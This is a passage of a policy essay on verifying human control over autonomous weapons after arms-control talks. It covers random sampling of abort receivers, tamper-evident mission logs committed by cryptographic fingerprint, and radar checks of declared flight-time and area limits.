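Secrecy makes inspection harder, but a state that revealed exactly how its weapons receive a stop command could help an enemy send or block one. At the September talks, Türkiye said the final report should not require states to share source code or training data. The voluntary exchanges proposed by the United States would inform outsiders of a government's stated practices, but would not show whether its units follow them.

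Inspectors could still check some things without seeing the code. Suppose a country declares that all its attack drones carry a receiver for an abort command. If inspectors picked 59 at random and found a working receiver in each, they could say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the fleet had one. They could also watch crews respond to staged failures and record only how long they took to stop the weapon. Inspectors would have to choose the crews at random too, or the government would send its best crews.

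A log would help investigators after an attack if it recorded the time of activation, the limits the commander set, each target and how the software labelled it, the state of the radio link, and the times of any stop command and the weapon's response. They could then work out the intervention time and whether the operator was slow, the link was down or the weapon failed to carry out the command.

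The army being investigated would normally hold the log and could alter it. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, would partly solve this. Any change to the file produces a different fingerprint, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the fingerprint. The army could keep each log secret and send its fingerprint to a neutral body soon after the mission. If an investigation followed, the army would hand over the log, and investigators would check that it matched the fingerprint. This would reveal changes made after the army sent the fingerprint, but not false entries made before. Numbering every activation in sequence would make it harder to leave out an embarrassing mission.

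The same method could reveal a change of software. A state could register the fingerprint of the version that inspectors had seen tested, and investigators could compare it with the fingerprint of software recovered from a wreck. Wreckage can preserve such evidence, as the unencrypted computers from Zaporizhzhia showed. But an explosion may destroy the evidence, and the side that recovers the wreckage may tamper with it.

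None of the drafts created an outside body to investigate and report incidents. The December version called only for "effective internal mechanisms" to do this, which leaves each army to examine its own conduct. Deleting "traceable" from the final text also removed an obvious basis for requiring records.

Some of the proposed limits would be easier to check from outside than an override. If a government had declared a maximum flight time of 20 minutes for a type of drone and one struck three hours after launch, radar tracks could expose the breach without access to the drone's software. A strike 50 kilometres outside a declared area would be similarly hard to explain away. But commanders would not announce an area in advance, because the enemy could then avoid it. They would have to lodge it secretly before the mission, for example as another fingerprint, and reveal it only if someone disputed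 the attack.
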